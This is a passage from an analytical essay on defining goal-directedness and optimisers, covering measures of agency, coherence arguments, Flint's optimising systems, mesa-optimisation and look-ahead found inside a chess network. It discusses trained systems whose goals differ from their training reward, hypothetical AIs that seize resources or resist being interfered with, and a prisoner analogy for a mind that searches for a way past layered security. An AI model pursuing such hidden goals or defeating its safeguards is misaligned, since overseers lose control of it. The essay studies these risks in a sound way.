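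For the triangle that switches goals, the agent description includes a small chance of a switch at each step. Without that, the agent description scores 92.1 and the device description scores better. The same movements can therefore be classified as those of an "agent" or a "device", depending on whether the observer thought to let agents switch goals.

The method gives a 92% probability that the random walk is a device, but this only means that the device description fits less badly than the other one. Assuming that all four moves are equally likely at every step would give about 138.6, which is better than either description. The method has no third category for behaviour that neither description fits.

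Another difficulty arises when the devices include every possible program, with shorter programs given more weight. Some of those programs consist of a planner with a goal written into it, so any agent can be redescribed as a device. The planner adds only a fixed length to the program, which hardly matters over a long history. The paper suggests a weighting that also penalises slow programs. But this penalty doesn't count the computation that agents use for planning, so now everything may look like an agent, and the paper proposes a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. It acknowledges that the result is a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

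### Measuring how far behaviour serves a goal

Being an agent may be a matter of degree, since even a careless player is playing to win. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better they can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by guessing. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. It can see where the cheese is, and it goes towards it 80% of the time. The observer imagines mice at every level of success, from always missing the cheese to always getting it. Each imagined mouse behaves as randomly as its success rate allows, which is what "maximum entropy" means here. The observer then uses whichever imagined mouse best predicts the real one, in this case the one that succeeds 80% of the time.

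The score for a prediction is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Giving each option a probability of 0.5 scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that wanders at random gets 0.

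A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. The paper notes that one could give this score a minus sign instead.

They tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made the agent's choices more random, its score fell towards zero. They also enlarged the goal from one square to four while keeping the agent's play perfect. Its score for the intended goal fell, because more ways of behaving now succeeded, so success was weaker evidence of a goal. Yudkowsky's measure similarly gives fewer bits for hitting a larger target. When the researchers instead searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the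 nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted those in particular.

The result depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. If these include the system's own actions, every system that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score, since it perfectly achieves the goal of doing what it does. The authors therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little. If the observer never thinks of the outcome that a system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

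### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They first remove the cheese, leaving an empty grid. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering about. They then replace the mouse with a stone. Because a stone can't move, it is already doing the best it could do to get cheese.

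Neither case is as damaging as it looks. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that this may answer the objection about the stone. They object that zero is also the highest possible score in such cases, which would make all behaviours equally goal-directed. But the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, and an empty grid provides none. A hungry mouse may want cheese just as much there, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

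In a third variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. If only ending up there counts, all behaviours do equally well and the score is again zero. If the observer also counts how soon the mouse arrives, the score may rise, even though the mouse's behaviour is the same.

Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat now, to keep the cheese from another mouse, or only to find something yellow. In a corridor with one piece of cheese, all these goals lead to the same movements and get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if the mouse's choices affect whether it gets fed only through where it ends up standing, its score for standing there is at least as high as its score for being fed. So the measure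 can't show that the mouse goes there only to get food.

An experimenter can separate some of these goals by changing the situation, for example by putting a yellow sponge at one end and white cheese at the other. A change of this kind showed that a network trained on a video game went to the right-hand end instead of to the coin. But other goals always remain that no experiment so far has separated.

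Rajcic and Søgaard add that real agents respond to one another. If one mouse watches another walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move then depends on what it expects the other to think, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. They conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They accept that such scores can be useful in practice if researchers are clear about the assumptions.

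A score is relative to choices the observer makes, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground. An observer has to choose between them to state her speed, but can still get the answer wrong after choosing. Similarly, once an observer has fixed the outcomes and the range of situations, the mouse's score depends only on the mouse. Any report of the score therefore needs to state both choices.

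### Every system has some goal that fits it

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) raise a more radical doubt in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, where they ask mathematically when an observer can consistently treat a system as pursuing a goal. They pair the system with an imagined environment that sometimes produces a signal of success and needn't resemble the real one. If no other behaviour would be more likely to produce that signal at least once, the observer may treat the system as believing that it lives in this environment and wanting success there.

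Every system passes this test for some environment. For instance, if success is impossible, all behaviours are equally good and so all are optimal. This case is trivial, but the paper also proves that for any deterministic system, meaning one that always responds in the same way to the same history, there is an environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), by the same three writers, proves this by constructing the environment from the system's behaviour. As long as the system keeps to its actual behaviour, it has a 3/4 chance of success at each step, so it is certain to succeed eventually. If it ever departs from that behaviour, success becomes impossible. A system that departs at the third step therefore has a 1 in 64 chance of never succeeding. On this reading, the one-line program that returns 1.41421 is a perfectly rational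 agent that believes any other output would make success impossible.

The authors call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour, and they name the method of *Agents and Devices* as one that has to overcome it. Simon McGregor co-wrote that paper too. He and his colleagues question, in the second of the 2025 papers, whether agents can be told apart from non-agents in this way even in principle.

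McGregor and colleagues' theorem, however, is only about whether a reading exists, and Dennett's criterion also requires the reading to be efficient. The constructed environment has the system's entire behaviour written into it, so describing it is no shorter than giving a bit map, a full record of that behaviour. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't yet rank one reading above another, and they suspect that such a reading will rarely if ever help to explain a real agent. Their theorem therefore rules out a test based only on whether some goal fits. It doesn't rule out a test that compares the lengths of descriptions, though the result of that test would depend on the observer's weighting, a problem Orseau and colleagues ran into.

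Looking at what happens inside the system can narrow down the readings. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assign a belief to each of a machine's internal states. When the machine receives an observation and moves to a new state, the new state's belief must be the one that Bayes' rule would produce from the old belief. The machine's actions must also be best given those beliefs. This tests only consistency, not whether we can predict the machine better with the intentional stance than with physics, and the beliefs may still be about a world that doesn't exist.

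### Trying the stance on language models

Language models are a difficult case for the intentional stance. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can safely assume an animal wants food and safety, and then infer its beliefs from its actions, but with a language model they are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that without further assumptions it is impossible even in principle to infer both from behaviour, because many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour.

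Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoided this by stating the goal in the prompt and testing only for beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social-science experiment would produce the higher result. They asked each model 16 questions about each case. Some required a probability and others a decision, such as whether to take a bet.

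They then used some of the answers to estimate a single number for each case, the model's degree of belief, and predicted the other answers from it. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Estimating two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

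The weaker models were also sensitive to wording. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above one third, so offering a model this bet should lead to the same choices as telling it to act whenever the probability is above one third. But the weaker models often took the bet only at a higher probability. The strongest model hardly showed this effect.

In a further test on two of the models, about half of the variation in the probabilities a model stated for a given case came from the reasoning it had already written out. A belief can therefore belong to a single conversation, not only to the weights that all conversations share.

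This is good evidence that the intentional stance helps predict what capable models do, at least for single decisions about a yes-or-no question. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model has goals of its own, since the prompts supplied the goals.

### Does usefulness make a description less true?

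A sceptic of this type may think that a description chosen for its usefulness can't also state a fact about the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this view when it treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature. Dennett's own position was stronger, because he thought the patterns are there whether or not anyone uses them.

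Dennett seems to be right about this. An observer's interests and abilities determine whether it is worth describing a program by its goal, but not whether the resulting predictions come true. The Martian doesn't need the intentional stance, but the prediction that the car will arrive with the wine is still correct. Similarly, an underground railway map that shows the order of the stations but not the distances between them is useful to passengers and useless to someone digging a tunnel, but whether it shows the right order doesn't depend on who is reading it.

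But a useful description can be badly wrong about how something works. Sailors navigated for centuries by treating the stars as lights on a sphere that turned around the Earth. The sphere didn't exist, but the predictions were good because the pattern in the sky was real. Likewise, the success of "it wants to win" is evidence of a pattern in AlphaGo's moves, but not that its policy network compares moves by a score. Showing that a system is an optimiser in the sense that it searches internally requires evidence from inside the system.

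Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, finds it unclear how committed Dennett was to the reality of his patterns, and proposes a stricter criterion. Under this criterion, a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. This would favour ordinary goals over contrived ones without depending on what a particular observer finds convenient.

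Observers can also test a description by changing the system's surroundings. Levine imagines wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. "It keeps the room at 20 degrees" is now a wrong prediction, but "it switches on below 20 degrees" is still accurate. A person who turned up the heating and felt cold air would turn it off again. The person and the thermostat both keep a room warm in ordinary conditions, so a claim that either is optimising for warmth needs to specify the conditions it covers.

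## Whether everything counts as an optimiser

Hanson worried that any behaviour might be optimal under some ranking, and he was right. For anything a system has done, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to every other. No other behaviour could have scored higher, so the system has maximised this function. The same proof works for a chess champion and a stone. If maximising some utility function is enough to make something an optimiser, then everything is one, and we learn nothing about an intelligence by calling it an optimiser.

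*Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, reports that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". The group doesn't consider trivial goals a serious challenge, but thinks a good definition has to deal with them.

### Choosing the ranking afterwards

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power fails in the same way if someone chooses the ranking after seeing the result. Suppose again that there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes. If they fix the ranking beforehand, a random pick has one chance in 1,024 of coming first and scoring 10 bits. But if they have seen the result, they can write a ranking that puts it first, so any result can score 10 bits.

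One remedy is to subtract the length of the goal's description from the system's score for achieving it. Naming one outcome out of 1,024 takes 10 binary digits, or bits, because each digit halves the number of possibilities. A system that achieves the goal "produce outcome 617" therefore gets 10 bits for achieving it, minus the 10 bits needed to state it, for a score of zero.

Now suppose everyone has agreed in advance on a list of eight goals. Three binary digits are enough to pick one of them, so a perfect result on a listed goal counts as 10 − 3 = 7 bits. The three-bit deduction is fair because a random pick has at most 8 chances in 1,024 of coming first on one of the eight rankings, and 8/1,024 is 2⁻⁷. The deduction still depends on the list. If "produce outcome 617" had been on it, the deduction for that goal would also have been only three bits.

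### Do coherent preferences imply a goal?

The trivial utility function also matters to a long-running argument about advanced AI. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences obey a few rules, it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One rule is that preferences must not be circular. Someone with circular preferences might pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. They would then have the same fruit as before and three pence less.

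A very intelligent AI would presumably avoid such losses. Some people conclude that it would maximise a utility function, and so be goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) explains "goal-directed" as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah rejected the step from maximising a utility function to being goal-directed. A reply to him, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, sets out his argument like this:

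1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. Therefore, a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

The reply accepts that the argument is technically sound, though it holds that Shah missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

Shah gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches, perhaps because its motors are wired to a random number generator. Its behaviour maximises a function that gives a point for each twitch at the moment it happens. If the robot breaks down, that counts as optimal too, because the function also gives a point for breaking down at that moment. By contrast, an AI that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to prevent breakdowns and to secure electricity and spare parts, so it might be dangerous. The trivial function can't be used to tell the two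 machines apart in advance, because nobody can write it down without already knowing everything the robot will do.

The function needs some care if the system's behaviour can end its own existence. Suppose a robot gets one point for each step at which it does what it actually did, and at the third step it walked off a cliff. It scores 3. If it had stood still at that step, it would have lost one point but could have earned ten more over the next ten steps, so walking off the cliff was not optimal. Giving no points after the first departure from the actual behaviour fixes this, because standing still then scores only 2.

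All of this relies on a utility function that scores whole histories. The man with the fruit ends up with the same apple and three pence less, which is a mistake if he cares only about what he has at the end, but he may care about the history and enjoy trading in circles. We could block the trick by allowing only utility functions that score the state of the world at a given moment, as long as that state doesn't include a record of everything the system has done. But such functions can't represent someone who wants to keep a promise, because keeping it depends on what that person said earlier. The restriction also adds an assumption about what the AI cares about, and Shah's point is that the theorems don't supply it.

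Defenders of the original argument reply that training usually rewards later results, so it would eliminate a system that went round in circles wasting energy. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to care about results, but it depends on how people train them. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI, and denies only that a coherence theorem proves it. Grace argues that the coherence arguments imply at least a force towards goal-directed behaviour.

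EJT's *There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems said to show that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is never better and sometimes worse than another available strategy. EJT argues that no such theorems exist. If EJT is right, the argument fails regardless of the trivial function.

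### The bottle cap and the liver

Fixing the goal in advance rules out the trivial function, but it may still count too many things as optimisers. On one natural definition, a system optimises for a goal to the extent that the goal is achieved much better than it would be if the system were missing or acted randomly. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, gave two counterexamples to this definition.

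One of Filan's examples was a bottle cap, which came from his colleague Abram Demski. Without the cap, the water would soon evaporate or spill, so the cap greatly affects how much stays in the bottle. But the cap is only a rigid object. Filan admitted that the example doesn't work against every definition, because describing the cap as a rigid object of a certain shape is simpler than describing it as an optimiser.

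He therefore added the example of his liver. It seems absurd to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance, yet without it he would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything it could do that would make him much richer. A liver is also very complicated, so there is no short mechanical description of it to prefer over calling it an optimiser.

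A reader suggested that the liver and the cap are instead products of optimisers, since evolution produced the liver and a designer produced the cap. Filan replied that the suggested test would similarly connect the Earth's crust to the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer Holiday Inns without the crust.

Another reader gave a better answer by pointing out that a liver responds to the blood and not to the bank account. Filan's liver releases more sugar if his blood sugar falls, but carries on as before if a thief empties his account. So the liver does steer something, as Filan agrees, but not his money. The difference shows up only when something disturbs his blood sugar or his bank balance.

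### Flint's definition

Alex Flint made disturbances central to his definition of an optimising system in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations (complete arrangements of its parts) from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if something disturbs it along the way. One of his examples is the gradient program for the square root of two, which recovers when someone overwrites its estimate.

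The definition covers the whole system, including whatever is being changed. When people build a house, the system contains the builders, the bricks and the site. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Flint doesn't assume that one part of the system optimises the rest.

Flint excludes the bottle cap because the basin and the target both consist of the configurations with the water inside the bottle, so the target is no smaller than the basin. The cap also does nothing to bring back a water molecule that gets out. A reader imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Given enough time, all the loose water in the room would end up in the bottle, and this would be an optimising system. Flint accepted a similar case, a container that collects water by evaporation and condensation.

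He holds that the person, the liver and the economy together form an optimising system for money. He thinks the question of whether the liver is the part that optimises has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting". This is right about money, to which the liver contributes only by keeping its owner alive. But it is too pessimistic as a general rule, because we can keep the rest of the body as it is and find out which quantities the liver corrects.

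### Balls, trees and black holes

A ball in a valley meets Flint's definition. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone pushes it on the way. Flint accepts this, but considers the ball a weak case. A barrier across the slope would stop it, whereas a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. He sees a continuous scale from the ball to the robot.

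A **tree** is a much stronger case. It grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and many trees send up a new trunk if someone cuts them down. The tree has no separate part that optimises the rest. Even its DNA, which might seem the best candidate, is present in every cell and does nothing without the rest of the cell.

Flint says a satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because after a nudge it stays in a new orbit and doesn't return to the old one. A reader objected that thin air gradually slows many satellites until they fall. If the target is wreckage on the ground, such a satellite is an optimising system, and any thrusters that keep it in orbit are a disturbance. If the target is instead a particular orbit, the thrusters are part of the optimising system and the air is the disturbance. So we can apply the definition only after choosing a target and deciding what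 belongs to the system.

A metal bar is a harder case because it seems to be an optimising system. If one end is hot and the other cold, the temperature evens out, and it evens out again if someone warms the middle. There are also far more uneven patterns of temperature than even ones. Flint had already considered a similar case, the universe as a whole, which moves towards maximum disorder. He excludes it, or counts it as an extremely weak optimising system, because almost all possible arrangements of matter are already close to maximum disorder, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin.

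Whether the same reply works for the bar depends on how one counts. Suppose the bar contains 100 packets of heat, each in either the left half or the right half, and call it roughly even if 40 to 60 packets are on the left. If one counts every arrangement of individual packets, about 96% are roughly even, which is nearly the whole basin. If one counts only the totals, just 21 of the 101 possibilities, from 0 to 100 packets on the left, are roughly even. The bar is therefore hardly an optimiser by the first count and a modest one by the second. Physics doesn't determine which count to use, though people who handle metal bars usually care about temperatures, not individual packets.

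Another reader asked whether a galaxy is optimising for a big black hole if the black hole at its centre keeps pulling in matter and growing. Flint said yes. He compared the black hole to a ball rolling downhill, since it doesn't respond in any meaningful way to obstacles, and concluded that his definition was not yet a good definition of agency.

A reviewer of Flint's essay argued that this makes the definition too broad to be useful for thinking about AI risk. Flint's optimising systems are what mathematicians call dynamical systems with attractors, and they include both bacteria spreading through a population and a climate that keeps getting warmer, two problems that need quite different responses. *Defining optimization* accepts this breadth, holding that attractors do represent optimisers and that agents are simply the more interesting kind.

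### How large is the space of possibilities?

You can make a system look like a powerful optimiser without changing anything it does. Suppose a system has 16 possible states and always ends up in one of them. The target is 1/16 of the basin, so the system scores 4 bits. Now add 20 switches that affect nothing else and that the system sets to "off" at every step. The switches can be set in over a million ways, so the basin is over a million times as large. There is still only one target state, so the score rises to 24 bits.

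The reader who raised this problem also gave the less artificial example of a program that keeps setting a number to zero. The program scores 8 bits if the number takes up 8 bits of memory and 64 if it takes up 64, though the job is no harder. The reader suggested using the simplest description of the possible states, but expected that observers with different ideas of simplicity would still disagree.

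Counting fails if there are infinitely many possibilities. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of a program for finding the square root of 2, which can start from any positive number and ends up close to the root. The numbers between 1.414 and 1.415 can be paired off one to one with all the positive numbers. By this way of counting, the target is no smaller than the basin, yet the program has plainly done some optimising. Assigning probabilities to the starting points would solve this, but the answer would then depend on the probabilities, as it does for Yudkowsky's measure.

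Some goals have no target set. For example, someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever speed they have reached. A ranking of states could replace the target set, but Flint saw that this could bring back the problem of everything counting as an optimiser, since there is always some ranking that a system appears to be moving up.

A reader answered with the example of a rock in a box. If someone takes the rock out, it doesn't go back, so its behaviour fits only a ranking that treats all places as equally good. Flint agreed, and came to think that a definition based on rankings might work if it also measured the degree of optimisation and gave cases like this a score of zero. Requiring a system to recover from disturbances therefore limits which rankings fit it, even when the observer is free to choose the ranking.

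### An answer in one step

Flint's definition also seems to leave out some real optimisers. Suppose a program has to find the lowest point of (x − 3)². It works out that the slope is 2(x − 3), sets this to zero, and solves to get x = 3. Unlike the gradient program, it never gradually improves an estimate. If someone changes a symbol halfway through the algebra, the program will probably give a wrong answer.

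The reader who proposed this example thought the program was clearly an optimiser, and that a definition shouldn't exclude it for lacking a starting point and a path. The usual optimisation problem, to find the x with the best score, doesn't involve time. Flint called the case fascinating, but asked what was wrong with his definition involving time. Someone else suggested calling a program that finds the best value a "maximiser", and keeping "optimiser" for systems that improve things step by step.

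Whether the algebraic program is an optimiser depends partly on how the word is defined. It is one in the broad sense, because it reliably produces an output that scores well. But it doesn't keep steering towards that output if something interferes, so we shouldn't expect it to recover from a disturbance as the gradient program does.

### Comparing the remedies

Requiring the goal to have a short description rules out both the trivial utility function and the environments constructed by McGregor and colleagues, because neither is shorter than a full record of the behaviour. But "keep the water in", "even out the temperature" and "make money for the owner" are short, so this requirement alone excludes hardly any of the other cases. If the goal must also explain the behaviour better than a description of the mechanism does, as in the Bayesian comparison of agents and devices, the ball and the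 bottle cap are excluded too. The liver may not be, because its mechanism is so complicated.

Robustness to obstacles is a better test. It distinguishes the ball from the robot that lifts the ball over a barrier, and an ordinary bottle cap from an imaginary superintelligent one with mechanical arms, which would fight to stay on the bottle. It can also count as an optimiser a system that Flint's definition would miss. Suppose an AI aims to keep a chess set in a certain position, but will lose all interest if anyone disturbs it. The target is the same size as the basin, as it is for the bottle cap, but the AI will go to great lengths to stop people from touching the pieces.

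It is hard to say what counts as an obstacle. A metal bar still conducts heat after losing a small piece, but the same loss may disable a computer, and someone can stop even a very powerful AI by flicking the right switch in time. If the test were how much damage a system can take, the bar would be a better optimiser than either. The test therefore has to concern obstacles between the system and its goal, not damage to the system. This requires some idea of which part is doing the optimising, which Flint had hoped to do without.

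Another possible requirement is retargetability, which Flint uses to describe optimising systems but does not require of them. A robot that carries a vase to one place will carry it to another if someone changes a few numbers in its memory. No change that small will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. Making a tree grow leaves of another shape would require altering the DNA in all its cells. One proposal uses retargetability to define an optimiser. A system counts if it is much easier to describe how to change it into a system that is good at some other task than to describe that other system from scratch. A toaster does not count, because its parts are of little use for anything other than making toast.

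To count as retargeting, a change has to specify a new goal rather than a new answer. Otherwise even the one-line program for the square root of two would be retargetable, since someone could store a different number in it. A thermostat's user can turn the dial to 23 degrees without knowing when the heating should come on. Putting ice next to the sensor would also make the room warmer. People can often redirect a goal-seeking system by changing what it senses, but changing what its outputs do is more likely to break it.

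| Case and suggested goal | Short goal? | Gets round obstacles? | Easily retargeted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot twitching at random, trivial function | No | No | No |
| Bottle cap, keeping water in | Yes | No | No |
| Liver, making money | Yes | No | No |
| Ball in a valley, reaching the bottom | Yes | No | No |
| Metal bar, evening out its temperature | Yes | No | No |
| Black hole, growing | Yes | No | No |
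| Tree, reaching full size | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Thermostat, keeping a room at 20 degrees | Yes | Some | Yes |
| Algebraic program, finding the lowest point | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chess program that looks ahead, winning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Robustness to obstacles is the best test of whether a system will find another way when its usual route is blocked. It misclassifies only the algebraic program, and only if one uses "optimiser" in the broad sense. Retargetability classifies the algebraic program correctly, but it misses the tree, and it would miss a chess program made entirely of rules that are useless for any other game. Retargetability is better evidence that a system's goal is separate from its means of achieving it. None of these tests would satisfy Filan, who wanted to identify an optimiser from its internal workings before anyone ran it. The definition based on internal search is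 an attempt to make that possible.

### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers have raised the same objection to the idea that a physical object runs an algorithm, so calling a mind or an AI an algorithm instead of an optimiser may not avoid it. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer. Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

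A program that turns a light on, off, on and off again illustrates such an argument. A rock is always changing slightly, so over four seconds it passes through four different physical states. An observer can define "on" as the rock's state in the first or third second, and "off" as its state in the second or fourth. The rock then goes through the same sequence as the program. As with the trivial utility function, the observer has watched what happened and then written a description to fit.

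David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a system runs a program only if it would also have behaved correctly in other circumstances. Suppose someone matches a rock's states to the steps mergesort takes to sort the list 3, 1, 2. A laptop running mergesort would also have sorted 2, 3, 1 if the user had typed that instead. The description of the rock covers only one run, so it gives no reason to think the rock would have handled another list correctly.

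Chalmers found this requirement not quite enough. A rock containing a reliable clock and a dial could still meet it for simple programs that take no input, if each position of the dial stood for a different starting state. He therefore also required the program's state to have many parts, such as the separate items in a list. Each part must correspond to a different part of the physical system, and those physical parts must affect one another as the program specifies.

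Chalmers and Flint both rely on what a system would do if things were different. Anyone who rejects "optimiser" because it fits everything needs a requirement of this kind to keep "algorithm" from fitting everything too, and could then use one for "optimiser" as well. The two terms still cover different things, since a laptop running mergesort is running an algorithm but doesn't recover if someone disturbs a half it has already sorted.

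## Whether an optimiser must search, and what is found inside trained networks

Some writers hold that a system can reliably reach a target without being an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues use a strict definition, which requires an internal search guided by an explicit objective. Applying this definition means looking inside the system, which researchers have begun to do with trained networks.

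Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two objectives that can look the same from outside. A system's behavioural objective is the one it appears to pursue. Arguably even a brick has one, since some trivial goal fits any behaviour. A mesa-objective is the one a trained network uses to choose between options when it searches, so only a network that searches has one. Hubinger and colleagues expect such a network to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in unfamiliar situations, because it computes its behaviour from that objective each time.

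In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said he prefers this definition to one based on the intentional stance because he wants to know how likely training is to produce an optimiser, which he finds hard to say "if you don't know what an optimizer looks like". He also expects training to favour search, because search is a fairly simple procedure that works in many situations. But according to a footnote in the original paper, search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the paper's main concern, a system that pushes the world in a consistent and unsafe direction.

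### Selection and control

Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimiser" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try options and discard them. For example, a bridge-design program might generate a thousand designs, score each one and output the best, using only computing time on the 999 it rejects. A control process gets only one attempt. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which steers by its sensors and can't go back to try another path. Each turn it makes also changes which turns are possible next.

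Optimisation power is easier to measure for selection. The bridge program's options are all available, so an observer can compare the chosen design with a random one. The missile takes only one path, so the observer has to decide which other paths to count and what the missile would have done without steering.

The internal-search definition covers selection and leaves out pure control. It excludes bottle caps, which Demski agrees nobody needs to worry about, but it also excludes plants, which he compares to very complex thermostats. Plants achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings, apparently without representing a target. A guided missile could use a simple world model to track its target and a formula to calculate its course. It would steer towards an objective that it represents, but it would not meet the definition because it never compares alternatives.

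Selection and control often occur together. A chess program plays one real game, in which every move counts, so it is a controller. It chooses each move by selection, trying out many continuations that it never plays. Demski calls this the best way anyone knows to build a very powerful controller. However, the search is only as good as the program's model of the world. A route planner with an old map may find the best route on the map and send the driver to a closed road. A good search also contains some control, because examining an option takes time and the program has to decide which one to examine next.

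Demski didn't find an exact boundary between selection and control. He considered saying that only the final result matters in selection, whereas every step matters in control. But natural selection doesn't fit, because each trial is an organism's actual life. He came to suspect that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. Even so, his examples show that something can steer reliably towards a target without searching, so search is necessary for optimisation only under the stricter definition.

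### Do people pass the test?

Hubinger and colleagues offered human beings as an example of mesa-optimisers, but Matthew Barnett doubts that people meet the definition. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, he argues that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives before an action, so behaviour depends mostly on the heuristics that suggest them. He also sees little reason to think that the brain compares them against an explicit objective. His account is close to the toolbox view of human minds.

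Barnett gave the example of a network trained on a game with chests and keys. The network learns to go to the nearest key because doing so tends to earn reward in training. It could do this with a simple rule, such as following the wall until a key is in sight and then moving towards it. An observer would probably say that the network wants keys, and it might go on collecting them where they are useless, but it needs no internal search. Barnett therefore preferred to describe the danger by its outcome, as "malign generalisation", in which a system does something in new situations that is worse than failing completely. He also warned that if a network has no explicit objective, tools designed to find one inside it may not work.

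One person replied that terrorists planning an attack surely do search through possible plans. Barnett answered that he was thinking of more typical actions, such as walking around or looking for food. Another reply gave the example of three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all the time. Carol never does, though she would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends one hour working on his escape. If the prison has five layers of security and each fails one time in ten, Carol has about one chance in 100,000 of getting past them all. Bob will look for a plan that defeats all five at once, so he is nearly as dangerous as Alice.

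Bob shows that a mind can consist mostly of habits and still do some searching that matters a great deal. Researchers examining a trained network should therefore ask whether it searches, when it does so, and how much the search affects its behaviour. One of the paper's authors was willing to drop the claim that "optimiser" describes agents well, but he kept the claim, which doesn't depend on search, that a trained system's goals can differ from the reward used to train it.

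### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. Like AlphaGo's policy network, Leela's network can choose a strong move straight from the position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network on its own to find out whether it relies on how the position looks or works out what will happen next.

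The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network could not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, something inside it should represent the rook's arrival on h4 before any piece has moved.

The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a square in that square's numbers. They used activation patching, which means replacing some of a network's internal numbers with those from a slightly different input to see how the output changes. Replacing the numbers for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to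 13%. Doing the same for the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square altered in the input, would reduce 50% only to about 37%.

They then found a component that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first's. Setting one number in it to zero, of about 1.5 million of that type in the network, would have reduced a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's internal state. It identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for one trained on an untrained copy of Leela. Diogo Cruz later identified more such components in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025).

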